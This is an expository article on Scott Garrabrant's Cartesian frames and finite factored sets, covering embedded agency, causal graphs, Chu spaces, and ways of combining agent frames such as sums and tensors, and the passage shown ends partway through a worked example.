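# Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

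## The line between agent and environment, and the notions needed to study it

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are two mathematical formalisms that Scott Garrabrant developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work on AI safety. Cartesian frames, from 2020, describe ways of dividing a set of possible worlds between an agent that chooses and an environment that responds. Finite factored sets, from 2021, present a set as a product of independent factors. These factors determine which variables are independent and which come first. The subject lies between decision theory, which studies how to choose well, and causal inference, which studies how to infer causes from statistics. Unlike these older theories, Cartesian frames do not assume a fixed boundary around the agent, and finite factored sets do not assume a ready-made list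 of variables.

### An agent that is part of its world

In the usual model of rational action, an agent receives inputs from an environment, sends outputs back, and chooses the outputs that score best. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a pure example of this model. At each step, the agent emits an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI holds a probability distribution over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

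*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows what this leaves out by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy acts in the real world. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than the world she is trying to model. She can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

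It's not obvious what it means for Emmy to choose. Alexei can treat the game as a function and compare what it returns for different button presses. Emmy will take only one action, and which one she takes is another fact about the world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, so it has to divide by zero to calculate what to expect given that it takes the $5.

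An agent that reasons by proof can not only get stuck but also choose $5 over $10. Suppose it knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what its actions lead to. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. If such a proof existed, the agent would take the $5, and "if it takes the $10, it gets 0" would be true only because it doesn't take the $10. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can prove the statement itself. The bad proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

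A little uncertainty about its own action doesn't reliably help the agent. If it thinks it would deviate from its habit only when a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it can calculate what deviating would lead to, but the answer will describe what happens when an agent is damaged.

It is also unclear where Emmy ends. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, one of them might reasonably count its decision as controlling both robots or only itself, depending on where one draws the boundary of the self.

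### Several boundaries in one world

The boundary is a matter of choice in much more ordinary cases too. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) uses the example of a corporation. For some purposes, the agent is the whole corporation, and its customers and competitors are the environment. For others, the agent is the sales department, and the environment includes what the finance department does with the budget. If the agent is one personal assistant in sales, the rest of the sales department is also part of the environment. The assistant is part of both the sales department and the corporation, but not of the finance department. These descriptions cover the same events but differ in which ones count as somebody's choice. A group may also have options that none of its members has alone.

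An agent's outputs, like the agent itself, can be defined in more than one way. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) gives the example of a person speaking, whose output could be the way they move their mouth or the words they say. Garrabrant proposes treating each division into agent and environment as one "frame" among many that fit the same set of worlds, and studying how the frames relate to each other.

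This approach answers only part of the problem of embedded agency. Within any one frame, the agent is still separate from its environment and chooses freely from a set of options. Garrabrant explicitly takes this freedom as basic. The approach therefore addresses where the line between agent and environment could go and what follows from moving it. It doesn't explain how a piece of the physical world that will in fact do one thing comes to have options at all, which is the central difficulty in the case of the $5 and the $10.

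### A list of variables that someone has chosen

The *Introduction* also criticizes traditional models of agency for assuming one particular way of dividing the world into variables. Garrabrant later made the same criticism of the leading theory of causal inference, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's theory starts with a collection of variables and a joint probability distribution over them, which gives a probability for every combination of their values. From these, one can often infer which variables influence which, and therefore which come earlier, without any experiment.

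In his talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant ranks Pearl's work as the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein. But he also says that Pearl is "kind of cheating", because the words "given a collection of variables" hide much of the work. The inference depends on a decision about how to divide up the world as well as on statistics. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom. All of the doctor's later reasoning may rest on a wrong division of the situation into causally relevant variables, and one would like a theory that lets the reasoner compare different divisions.

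The underlying disagreement is more philosophical. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant calls his position "variable non-realism", the view that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. If two variables are exact copies of each other, he thinks it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable depends on, whereas a diagram with arrows would require choosing one.

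Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, which concern the boundary between agent and environment, before turning to variables with finite factored sets. The posts on Cartesian frames date from October 2020. In slides also titled *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) calls Hutter's agent model, Pearl's book *Causality* and game theory the "conceptual parents" of the theory. Finite factored sets followed in May 2021 with a talk, which the Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* lists in the programme of a summit on AI safety and applied category theory. Garrabrant posted a transcript on May 23. Papers on both theories appeared on the preprint server arXiv in September 2021, as MIRI's *September 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced. In December 2024, *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) recast finite factored sets as an alternative to causal graphs that also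 covers variables computed from other variables.

### Worlds, products and partitions

Both theories start from a *set of possible worlds*, the ways things could turn out. The modeller chooses how finely to describe them. If all that matters is whether it rains and whether a certain person carries an umbrella, there are four worlds. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a coarse set of worlds distinguishes Amy having a sandwich for lunch from her having spaghetti, and a finer set also distinguishes red socks from yellow ones.

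The *Cartesian product* of two sets is the set of all pairs with one member from each. The product of {umbrella, no umbrella} and {rain, sun} has 2 × 2 = 4 members, and these are the four worlds just mentioned.

A *partition* of a set divides it into non-empty parts that don't overlap and together cover the whole. The four worlds have fifteen partitions, and "is it raining?" is one of them, with two worlds in each part. A partition can be thought of as a question whose possible answers are the parts, or as a variable whose possible values are the parts. Pearl notes in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009), the first chapter of *Causality*, that each variable can be viewed as a partition of the states of the world. By this definition, "does the umbrella match the weather?" is as good a variable as "is it raining?", though few people would think to include it in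 a list of variables.

One partition is *finer* than another, or a *refinement* of it, if it puts two elements in different parts whenever the other does. The *common refinement* of two partitions puts two elements in different parts exactly when at least one of those partitions does. The common refinement of the rain question and the umbrella question puts each of the four worlds in its own part.

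### Independence

Two events are *independent* if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B)$$

Two variables are independent if, for every pair of their values, the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities. With two fair coins, the chance of two heads is 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, and the same is true of the other three combinations. Knowing how one coin fell doesn't change the probabilities for the other.

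*Conditional independence* is the same requirement after one has learned something, C:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$$

Learning something can make independent variables dependent. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues give the example of learning that two independent fair coins landed the same way. Each coin still has a 1/2 chance of heads, but the chance of two heads is now also 1/2, whereas independence would require 1/4. Learning something can also make dependent variables independent. Children with bigger feet read better, but one would expect this link to more or less disappear among children of the same age.

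### Causal graphs

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows never leads back to a node already visited. Pearl's standard example has five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and whether the pavement is wet affects whether it is slippery.

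One variable is an *ancestor* of another if you can follow arrows forwards from the first to the second. The season is an ancestor of slipperiness, but rain and the sprinkler are not ancestors of each other. Some authors also count every variable as its own ancestor. Garrabrant borrows as a model the rule that two variables are independent if they have no common ancestor. The rule needs this convention because otherwise a cause with no causes of its own would count as independent of its effects.

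The *Markov condition* ties the graph to the probabilities. It requires that each variable be independent of everything that isn't its descendant, once one knows the values of its direct causes. If you know that the pavement is wet, then the season, the rain and the sprinkler tell you nothing more about whether it is slippery. Equivalently, the joint distribution splits into one term per variable:

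$$P(s, r, k, w, l) = P(s)\,P(r \mid s)\,P(k \mid s)\,P(w \mid r, k)\,P(l \mid w)$$

Here s is the season, r is rain, k is the sprinkler, w is wetness and l is slipperiness. With four seasons and yes-or-no values for the rest, a full table of probabilities needs 63 separate numbers, and the product needs 17.

*d-separation* is the rule for reading conditional independence off the graph. Take any path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and a set of variables whose values one knows. The known set blocks the path if either of these holds:

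- The path contains a known variable at which the arrows do not collide, so that it passes through a chain (→ →) or a fork (← →).
- The path contains a variable at which two arrows collide (→ ←), and neither that variable nor any of its descendants is known.

The known set d-separates the two variables if it blocks every path between them. Rain and the sprinkler have two paths. One runs through the season, which is a fork, so knowing the season blocks it. The other runs through the wet pavement, where two arrows collide, so it stays blocked as long as one knows nothing about the pavement. Rain and the sprinkler are therefore independent given only the season. If one also learns that the pavement is slippery, the second path opens, and learning that it didn't rain then makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. A theorem by Thomas Verma and Pearl guarantees that d-separated variables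 are independent in every distribution that fits the graph, and that variables which are not d-separated are dependent in at least one such distribution (and in almost all of them).

*Faithfulness* is the converse of the Markov condition. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* formulates it as the condition that there are no independencies other than those the Markov condition entails. It fails when influences cancel. If a drug raises blood pressure directly and lowers it by exactly as much through a side effect, drug and blood pressure will look unrelated even though two paths in the graph connect them. Because such exact cancellation is possible, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) treats faithfulness as a methodological rule and not as a truth about causation.

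If both conditions hold and there are no hidden common causes, we can sometimes infer the direction of causation from correlations. Suppose X and Y are correlated, Y and Z are correlated, and X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y. Only the graph X → Y ← Z fits, so Y comes after both X and Z. If instead X and Z are correlated but become independent given Y, three graphs fit (two chains and a fork), and we can't tell from the statistics which is correct.

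All this depends on the variables being suitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple way for the Markov condition to fail, which dice can illustrate. If we roll three dice and record only the sum of the first and second and the sum of the second and third, the two sums are correlated because they share a die, yet neither causes the other. The condition can also fail when variables are too coarse. If we record only whether a numerical common cause was high or low, its effects will usually stay correlated even after we account for that record.

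Specialists in causal inference are familiar with the problem Garrabrant describes. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that ill-defined variables can lead standard search methods to false causal conclusions, and they propose a way to detect such variables in the data. Garrabrant proposes a more radical remedy. He would start with only a finite set of outcomes and a probability distribution on it, and count every partition of the set as a variable, so that nobody has to choose the variables. But many of these variables then determine one another's values, as the finest partition of the four umbrella worlds determines the other fourteen. Pearl's basic method cannot infer an order among variables related this closely without additional data from experiments.

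## What a Cartesian frame is

A Cartesian frame adds a chooser to a set of possible worlds. A frame over a set W of worlds consists of two further sets and a function:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

A is the set of agent options and E is the set of environment options. The dot is the *evaluation function*. If the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e, the resulting world is a · e. The definition doesn't include goals, probabilities or time.

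If both sets are finite, one can draw the frame as a matrix with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option and a world in each cell. Here is the frame for a person who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |

The world ur is the one with an umbrella and rain, and the other three names work the same way. In this frame each world appears exactly once, but in general a world can appear in several cells or in none. Every cell must contain a world.

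### Games, decisions and policies

The matrix looks like a *normal-form game*, the table in which game theorists list two players' strategies and payoffs. One can turn any frame into such a game by choosing a utility function for the agent and another for the environment, then replacing each world with its two utilities. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* calls it a bit odd to give the environment a utility function. The frame itself describes only what the agent could do, not what it will or ought to do.

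Decision theorists draw a similar table, with acts as rows, states of the world as columns and payoffs in the cells. In Newcomb's problem, a well-known example, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

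| | predicted one box | predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| **take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, yet people who take one box usually leave richer. The table is a frame only if all four cells are possible worlds, which they are if the predictor sometimes errs. If it can't err, W has only two worlds, and no column can hold the prediction fixed while the choice varies. The natural frame then has a single column, in which taking one box yields the million and taking both yields $1,000. In effect, the prediction is now part of the agent rather than the environment. The definition of a frame doesn't determine which table someone facing the predictor should use, but it shows that the usual one assumes choice and prediction can vary independently.

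The rows of a frame are not outputs. The *Introduction* describes them as possible ways the agent can choose to be. The difference shows up once the person with the umbrella can look out of the window before leaving:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **always carry it** | ur | us |
| **never carry it** | nr | ns |
| **carry it only in rain** | ur | ns |
| **carry it only in sun** | nr | us |

On any given day the person still either carries an umbrella or doesn't, but there are now four options because each one is a policy. Nothing in the frame makes some of these options basic and others compound. We could start from "always carry it" and "never carry it" and build the other two from them. We could also start from "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" and treat "always carry it" as the compound policy that matches in rain and mismatches in sun.

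Game theorists do the same when they convert a game played in turns into a table. In the *Introduction*'s example, one player divides 12 units by offering the other either 6 or 3. The responder accepts or rejects the offer, and rejection leaves both with nothing. The responder makes only one move but has four strategies, such as "accept 6 and reject 3". Garrabrant asks how much of the order of play one could recover from the table with all its labels deleted, leaving only the pattern of repeated entries. He wants to do the same for frames, using the matrix alone to derive what an agent can control, what it can observe and what comes first.

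### Morphisms

To compare two frames over the same worlds, we need a way to connect their options. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A *morphism* from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \qquad \text{for every } a \in A \text{ and } f \in F.$$

The function g translates C's agent options into D's. The function h goes the other way, translating D's environment options into C's. The equation, called the *adjointness condition*, requires both translations to lead to the same world.

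Take a driver who has two routes and then gains a third, and suppose that a possible world records only how many minutes the trip takes. With two routes, the frame C is:

| | clear | jam |
|---|---|---|
| **highway** | 20 | 60 |
| **back roads** | 35 | 35 |

Now add a tunnel, which may be open or shut. A driver who finds it shut has to turn back. The frame D is:

| | clear, open | clear, shut | jam, open | jam, shut |
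|---|---|---|---|---|
| **highway** | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| **back roads** | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| **tunnel** | 25 | 90 | 25 | 90 |

There is a morphism from C to D. Let g send each of the two old routes to itself, and let h drop the tunnel's status, so that "jam, shut" becomes "jam". With two routes and four columns, there are eight equations to check. For the highway and "jam, shut", the left side is the highway's travel time in a jam, 60 minutes, and the right side is the highway's entry in D's last column, also 60. The other three highway equations hold in the same way, and in the four back-roads equations both sides are 35.

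There is no morphism from D to C. Such a morphism would have to map the tunnel to one of the old routes and produce equal travel times, but the tunnel takes 25 or 90 minutes and the old routes take 20, 35 or 60.

Garrabrant's slides give two readings of a morphism from C to D. It is an interface through which C's agent can interact with D's environment, and its existence means that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. An agent can be stronger because it has more options or because less can go wrong. The driver with three routes can do everything the driver with two can, and has one more option. Less can go wrong for a driver who has only the two old routes but hears on the radio that there is no jam. That driver's frame has only the "clear" column, and there is a morphism from C to this frame as well.

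Two frames can each be stronger than the other in one of these ways. Suppose two people shake hands only if both reach out, and call one of them the agent and the other the environment. Three of the four cells then contain "no handshake". Compare this frame with one that has a single cell, also "no handshake". There are morphisms both ways, so each agent is at least as strong as the other, even though their situations differ. The larger frame gives its agent more options, while in the smaller one the environment has in effect promised not to reach out.

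### The category and its mirror image

A *category* consists of objects and morphisms between them. One must be able to follow one morphism by another, the grouping must not matter when one chains several, and every object must have an identity morphism that changes nothing. Frames over a fixed W satisfy all this. If (g₀, h₀) leads from C to D and (g₁, h₁) leads from D to a third frame with evaluation function ⋄, one composes the agent maps forwards and the environment maps backwards. The result is again a morphism, because for every option x of the third environment

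$$a \cdot h_0(h_1(x)) = g_0(a) \star h_1(x) = g_1(g_0(a)) \diamond x.$$

The *dual* of a frame, written C*, swaps agent and environment, which transposes the matrix. In the dual of the umbrella frame, the weather is the agent, with rain and sun as its options, and the person with or without an umbrella is the environment. Taking the dual also reverses morphisms, so (g, h) from C to D becomes (h, g) from D* to C*. In the driver example, adding the tunnel strengthens the driver and weakens the traffic. By duality, every theorem about agents has a counterpart about environments.

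It is less clear whether the counterpart means anything, because the weather doesn't choose the way a person does. The *Introduction* offers another reading, in which the environment options represent the agent's uncertainty about how the world depends on its behaviour. On that reading, the dual swaps "I could do this" with "the world could be like that". These two senses of "could" play the same role in the mathematics, but I don't think that symmetry alone is a reason to believe they are alike.

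### When two frames are the same

Suppose the person deciding about the umbrella also decides whether to whistle, so the matrix now has four rows. If the worlds don't include whistling, each row appears twice, and the extra option changes nothing the frame describes. *Chu are you?*, a 2021 introduction to the underlying mathematics, lists the terms for such cases. A matrix is *separable* if all its rows are different, *extensional* if all its columns are different, and *biextensional* if both hold. Deleting duplicate rows and columns until none remain gives the *biextensional collapse*. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if their collapses are the same apart from labels and the order of rows and columns.

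For example, both of these frames collapse to the same two-by-two matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_0 & w_1 & w_1 \\ w_2 & w_3 & w_3 \\ w_0 & w_1 & w_1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} w_2 & w_3 & w_2 \\ w_0 & w_1 & w_0 \\ w_2 & w_3 & w_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Morphisms can express the same idea. Two frames are equivalent when there are morphisms in both directions such that a round trip from either frame replaces each option only with one that has an identical row, and each environment option only with one that has an identical column. The handshake frames fail this test because a round trip from the larger one turns "reach out" into "don't reach out", which has a different row.

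Working up to this equivalence means distinguishing options only when they lead to different worlds. If whistling matters, the modeller can include it in the description of each world. There would then be eight worlds, and no row would be a duplicate.

### Fine and coarse worlds

The choice of worlds therefore does a lot of work, and we need a way to change it. Let p be a function that takes each fine-grained world in W to a coarser description in another set V. Any frame over W then gives a frame over V with the same options and the evaluation function

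$$a \star e = p(a \cdot e).$$

Suppose someone can take either fruit or chocolate from a kitchen that holds one kind of each. The fruit is an apple or a pear, and the chocolate is milk or dark, so there are four environment options:

| | apple, milk | apple, dark | pear, milk | pear, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **fruit** | apple | apple | pear | pear |
| **chocolate** | milk | dark | milk | dark |

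All four columns differ. If we use coarser worlds that don't distinguish milk chocolate from dark, every cell in the bottom row becomes "chocolate", so the first column matches the second and the third matches the fourth. The four environments collapse to two, which differ only in the fruit. If we also stop distinguishing apples from pears, only one column is left, and the agent's choice alone determines the coarse world.

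An agent can also lose its choice this way. If we describe the four umbrella worlds only by their weather, the two rows of the umbrella frame become identical and collapse into one. So whether a frame's agent has any choice depends partly on how finely we describe the world.

Morphisms are preserved when worlds are described more coarsely. Equal worlds in W have equal descriptions in V, so a pair of functions that satisfies the adjointness condition over W also satisfies it over V. The converse fails, since two frames can have a morphism between them over V only because the coarse description omits a difference that rules it out over W. The payoffs of a game are a coarse description of this kind, which treats all worlds of equal utility as the same.

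### Chu spaces

A Cartesian frame over W is exactly a *Chu space* over W, with the standard morphisms. Mathematicians knew about Chu spaces long before Garrabrant renamed them. As nLab's *Chu construction* explains, the general version replaces sets with the objects of any category that has a suitable product, and most attention has gone to the case where the matrix has only two possible entries.

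That case helps explain why one half of a morphism runs backwards. A topological space is a set of points together with a collection of "open" subsets. It can be written as a matrix with a row for each point and a column for each open set, where an entry is 1 if the point is in the set and 0 otherwise. A morphism between two such matrices maps points of the first space to points of the second, and open sets of the second back to open sets of the first. The adjointness condition requires that, for any open set in the second space, the points sent into it form an open set in the first, which is the definition of a continuous function. Partially ordered sets and several other familiar structures can be represented as Chu spaces in a similar way.

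In *The Chu construction*, Barr (2006) recounts how the construction came about. In 1975 he began a sabbatical in Zürich, where he studied categories that are their own mirror images. He wanted ones in which the morphisms between any two objects also form an object of the category, but he had built only a few examples, most of them with difficulty. In books on topological vector spaces he had noticed a way to pair a space with a set of functionals on it, which assign numbers to its vectors. The category of such pairs turned out to have the properties he wanted, and the construction used nothing special about vector spaces. Barr gave the "unpleasant details" to his student Po-Hsiang Chu, who worked them out in a 1978 master's thesis. Barr had assumed that the pairs came from Alexander Grothendieck, but he later traced them to George Mackey's thesis, published in 1945.

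Barr says that everyone, himself included, then more or less forgot the construction. In 1987 he learned of Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic, which treats premises as resources that a proof uses up. Barr's categories provide models of it, and he took Girard a copy of his 1979 book on them, which included Chu's work as an appendix. Vaughan Pratt later wrote a series of papers applying Chu spaces to theoretical computer science.

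So the category, the dual and the biextensional collapse already existed, and the basic ways of combining frames (choosing between two agents, or joining them as a team) also correspond to operations in linear logic. Garrabrant added the interpretation and the questions it suggests. Once rows are options and entries are worlds, it is natural to ask what a row can guarantee, when one agent is part of another, and which facts an agent can condition its choice on. Someone who thinks of the rows as points in a space has much less reason to ask these questions. "Cartesian" refers both to the Cartesian product of A and E and to Descartes's separation of the soul from the physical world. "Frame" is a loose analogy with linear algebra, where a frame is a generalised basis.

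### The assumption of free choice

A Cartesian frame expresses the assumption that the agent chooses freely by requiring every pair of an agent option and an environment option to lead to a world. This is a restriction, as Newcomb's problem showed. In the case of the two identical robots, if W contains only worlds in which they act alike, one robot can't be the agent while the other is its environment and chooses independently. We have to either put both robots' behaviour on the agent's side or add worlds in which they act differently.

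One reader of Garrabrant's first post had trouble with the evaluation function. The reader asked how two agent options differ if they lead to the same world in the same environment, and how an environment differs from a world. In the umbrella example, "always carry it" and "carry it only in rain" lead to the same world when it rains, but they would have led to different worlds in the sun. An environment option is a column, which specifies a world for each agent option, whereas a world is a single cell. I think this reply works, but it means that the difference between two options can lie entirely in worlds that don't come about.

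Another reader raised a problem about physics. The interesting frames are those in which several pairs of options lead to the same world, because if every pair led to a different one, a world would be little more than a record of the two choices. But the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so they never merge two different states into one. W must therefore be an abstraction, and the reader asked why many frames should share the same W if it is tailored to one agent.

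The premise seems right to me. If the worlds recorded every detail of the person's brain, "always carry it" and "carry it only in rain" would lead to different worlds even in the rain, because the person would be disposed differently. All eight cells of the policy frame would then differ. But Garrabrant intends W to be as coarse as the modeller likes, with maps connecting fine and coarse worlds. W is kept fixed because frames can be compared only if they share the same worlds. The sales department and the corporation, for example, can stand in a definite relation only if both frames describe the same events. The choice of W therefore needs its own defence, which the definition of a frame doesn't provide.

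Determinism is the hardest of these problems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who liked the theory, noted that it can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws. If the laws and the initial state allow only one future, W has one member, every cell contains it, and the frame has only one row and one column. Shah's answer is that a frame models agency from the inside. If you treat part of the world as able to choose, a frame is a suitable way to describe its perspective. We already do this with chess programs. Even if a program on a given machine is certain to make a particular move, it is still useful to list the moves open to it.

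I think this is a good defence of using frames, but it leaves the modeller to decide which alternatives count as open. The definition does little to constrain that decision, as Shah illustrates with a frame whose agent is the Earth's atmosphere. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the environment determines whether the ice sheets melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if only one does, and cool if neither does. Shah agrees that one shouldn't model the atmosphere as an agent, but this is still a valid Cartesian frame. Being able to write down a frame for something is therefore no evidence that it makes choices.

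## Combining frames: either agent, or both as a team

There are several ways to combine two frames over the same worlds into a new one. The new agent might have the options of either old agent, or it might act for both at once. Throughout, the two frames are C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), and ⋄ is the new frame's evaluation function.

### Sum and product

The *sum* gives one agent the options of both:

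$$C \oplus D = (A \sqcup B,\; E \times F,\; \diamond), \qquad x \diamond (e,f) = \begin{cases} x \cdot e & \text{if } x \in A \\ x \star f & \text{if } x \in B \end{cases}$$

The symbol ⊔ joins two sets but keeps their members distinct, so an option in both A and B counts twice. Garrabrant's *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) gives the example of Rebecca, who is a chess player choosing an opening in one frame and someone who wants lunch in the other, where she could put her plate down on the board and eat. The sum is the frame of a Rebecca who can do either. Its environment options are pairs because each one has to specify how the world responds to both chess moves and lunch.

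The *product* does the same for environments:

$$C \mathbin{\&} D = (A \times B,\; E \sqcup F,\; \diamond), \qquad (a,b) \diamond x = \begin{cases} a \cdot x & \text{if } x \in E \\ b \star x & \text{if } x \in F \end{cases}$$

Now the agent prepares an option for each frame, and the environment determines which frame applies. Garrabrant's slides illustrate this with the umbrella. Take one frame in which it is raining and another in which it is sunny, each with a single column and the options of carrying an umbrella or not. Their product is the frame of the person who can look out of the window, with each policy now written as a pair:

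| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella if rain, umbrella if sun** | ur | us |
| **none if rain, none if sun** | nr | ns |
| **umbrella if rain, none if sun** | ur | ns |
| **none if rain, umbrella if sun** | nr | us |

The sum of the same two frames has only one column:

| | the only environment |
|---|---|
| **rain frame, umbrella** | ur |
| **rain frame, none** | nr |
| **sun frame, umbrella** | us |
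| **sun frame, none** | ns |

In the sum, the agent picks both the weather and the umbrella, while in the product, the environment determines the weather and the agent can respond to it. Garrabrant bases one of his definitions of observation on this feature of the product.

There are morphisms from C and from D to their sum, and any other frame that both have morphisms to also has one from the sum. In terms of strength, the sum's agent is the weakest one that is at least as strong as both. The product's agent is the strongest one that is no stronger than either. Each operation is the other seen from the environment's side:

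$$C \mathbin{\&} D = (C^* \oplus D^*)^*$$

### The tensor

An agent that can act as Alice or as Bob is not yet a team. For a team, Garrabrant uses the *tensor*, which *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) compares to a supervisor controlling a mining robot and a drilling robot at the same time:

$$C \otimes D = (A \times B,\; \hom(C, D^*),\; \diamond), \qquad (a,b) \diamond (g,h) = a \cdot h(b) = b \star g(a)$$

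Each option consists of a choice for Alice and a choice for Bob. The environments are the morphisms from C to the dual of D.

To see why, let C be Alice's frame and D Bob's, and hold everything outside the team fixed. From Alice's side, Bob is part of the environment, so each thing Bob might do completes an environment for her. This gives a function h from B to E. From Bob's side, each thing Alice might do completes an environment for him, which gives a function g from A to F. If Alice does a and Bob does b, only one world results, so the two descriptions have to agree:

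$$a \cdot h(b) = b \star g(a) \qquad \text{for every } a \in A \text{ and } b \in B.$$

The dual D* has F as its agent options and B as its environment options. A morphism from C to D* is therefore a function from A to F together with a function from B to E, and the adjointness condition is the equation above.

Computing a tensor thus means finding every morphism between two frames. Garrabrant knows of no efficient general method even for deciding whether a morphism exists, and he conjectures that this decision problem is NP-complete, which would make it intractable for large frames.

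Garrabrant and colleagues hope that combining agents will help show whether rational individuals can form irrational groups. They contrast their approach with social choice theory, the field of Arrow's theorem, where the individuals and the group have preferences over the same alternatives. In their approach, a team's options can differ from its members', and one can hold the team and each member to the same standard, such as maximising expected utility. Frames would first need probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for later. A more basic difficulty is that the tensor can misrepresent the team.

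### Alice, Bob and a button

Suppose Alice and Bob can each press the same button, and a world records only whether anyone pressed it. Alice's frame is:

| | other presses | other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | pressed | pressed |
| **refrain** | pressed | not pressed |

Bob's frame looks the same. There are four functions g from Alice's options to Bob's columns and four functions h from Bob's options to Alice's columns, which makes 16 pairs. The four joint choices narrow them down:

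- If both press, both frames give "pressed" whatever g and h are, so there is no restriction.
- If Alice presses and Bob refrains, Alice's frame gives "pressed". Bob's frame agrees only in the column "other presses", so g(press) must be that column.
- If Bob presses and Alice refrains, the same reasoning makes h(press) the column "other presses".
- If both refrain, the frames agree only if g(refrain) and h(refrain) are both "other refrains" or both "other presses".

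Two morphisms are left, so the tensor has two environments:

| | nobody else presses | someone else presses |
|---|---|---|
| **both press** | pressed | pressed |
| **only Alice presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **only Bob presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **neither presses** | not pressed | pressed |

In the second column, the world is "pressed" even when Alice and Bob both refrain, so an unseen third party must be pressing the button. If there are only two people, this column shouldn't be there. The real team fully controls the button, whereas the tensor's agent can make sure that somebody presses it but can't stop the third party from pressing it.

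Deleting the duplicate rows from the tensor leaves Alice's own frame with its columns swapped. So under the tensor, Alice and Bob together have exactly the power that Alice had alone, and adding more people in the same way would not change this.

This happens because the two frames leave out information. Suppose a third person, Charlie, can press the button too. Alice's frame then has four columns, one for each combination of what Bob and Charlie do, but in three of them every entry is "pressed". It collapses to the same two-by-two frame as before, and so does Bob's. The same pair of frames therefore describes Alice and Bob whether or not Charlie can press the button. No operation that uses only these frames, up to biextensional equivalence, could return the right team in both cases. The tensor includes every environment consistent with the two frames.

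### Deleting the spurious columns

Garrabrant's remedy is to allow some of the columns to go. A *sub-tensor* of C and D has the same joint options as the tensor but only a subset X of its environments. It has to pass a test. Moving Bob's options into the environment must give back Alice's frame, and moving Alice's options there must give back Bob's:

$$(A,\; B \times X) \simeq C, \qquad (B,\; A \times X) \simeq D$$

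The evaluation functions on the left are those of the tensor with its arguments regrouped. In the button example, there are four candidates for X. Keeping both columns passes. Keeping only "nobody else presses" also passes, because Bob's two choices still give both of Alice's columns. Keeping only "someone else presses" fails, because Alice's frame would no longer contain the world "not pressed". Keeping no column also fails. There are therefore two sub-tensors, one of which is the real team.

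This is only a partial repair. The set now contains the right answer, but the modeller can't identify it without knowing whether anyone else is near the button.

Sums need a similar repair. In the prisoner's dilemma, let the worlds be Alice's payoffs. She gets 2 if both players cooperate, 0 if only she does, 3 if only Bob does and 1 if neither does. An Alice committed to cooperating has a frame with the single row (2, 0), and an Alice committed to defecting has the single row (3, 1). One might expect the sum to be the ordinary Alice, who can do either, but it is this frame:

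| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns make sense only if Bob can see her move. A *sub-sum* deletes columns from the sum, provided that each agent's rows, taken alone, still give back that agent's frame. Of the 16 ways to keep or delete these four columns, seven meet this condition. One is the ordinary dilemma. Another keeps only the last two columns, so Bob always reacts to Alice. The choice among sub-sums again depends on facts about Bob that neither original frame contains. Sub-sums and sub-tensors are the basis for the two main kinds of subagent.

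### Recording who pressed

For the button, there is another way out, which is to describe the worlds more finely. Let a world record who pressed. Alice's frame becomes:

| | Bob presses | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | both | only Alice |
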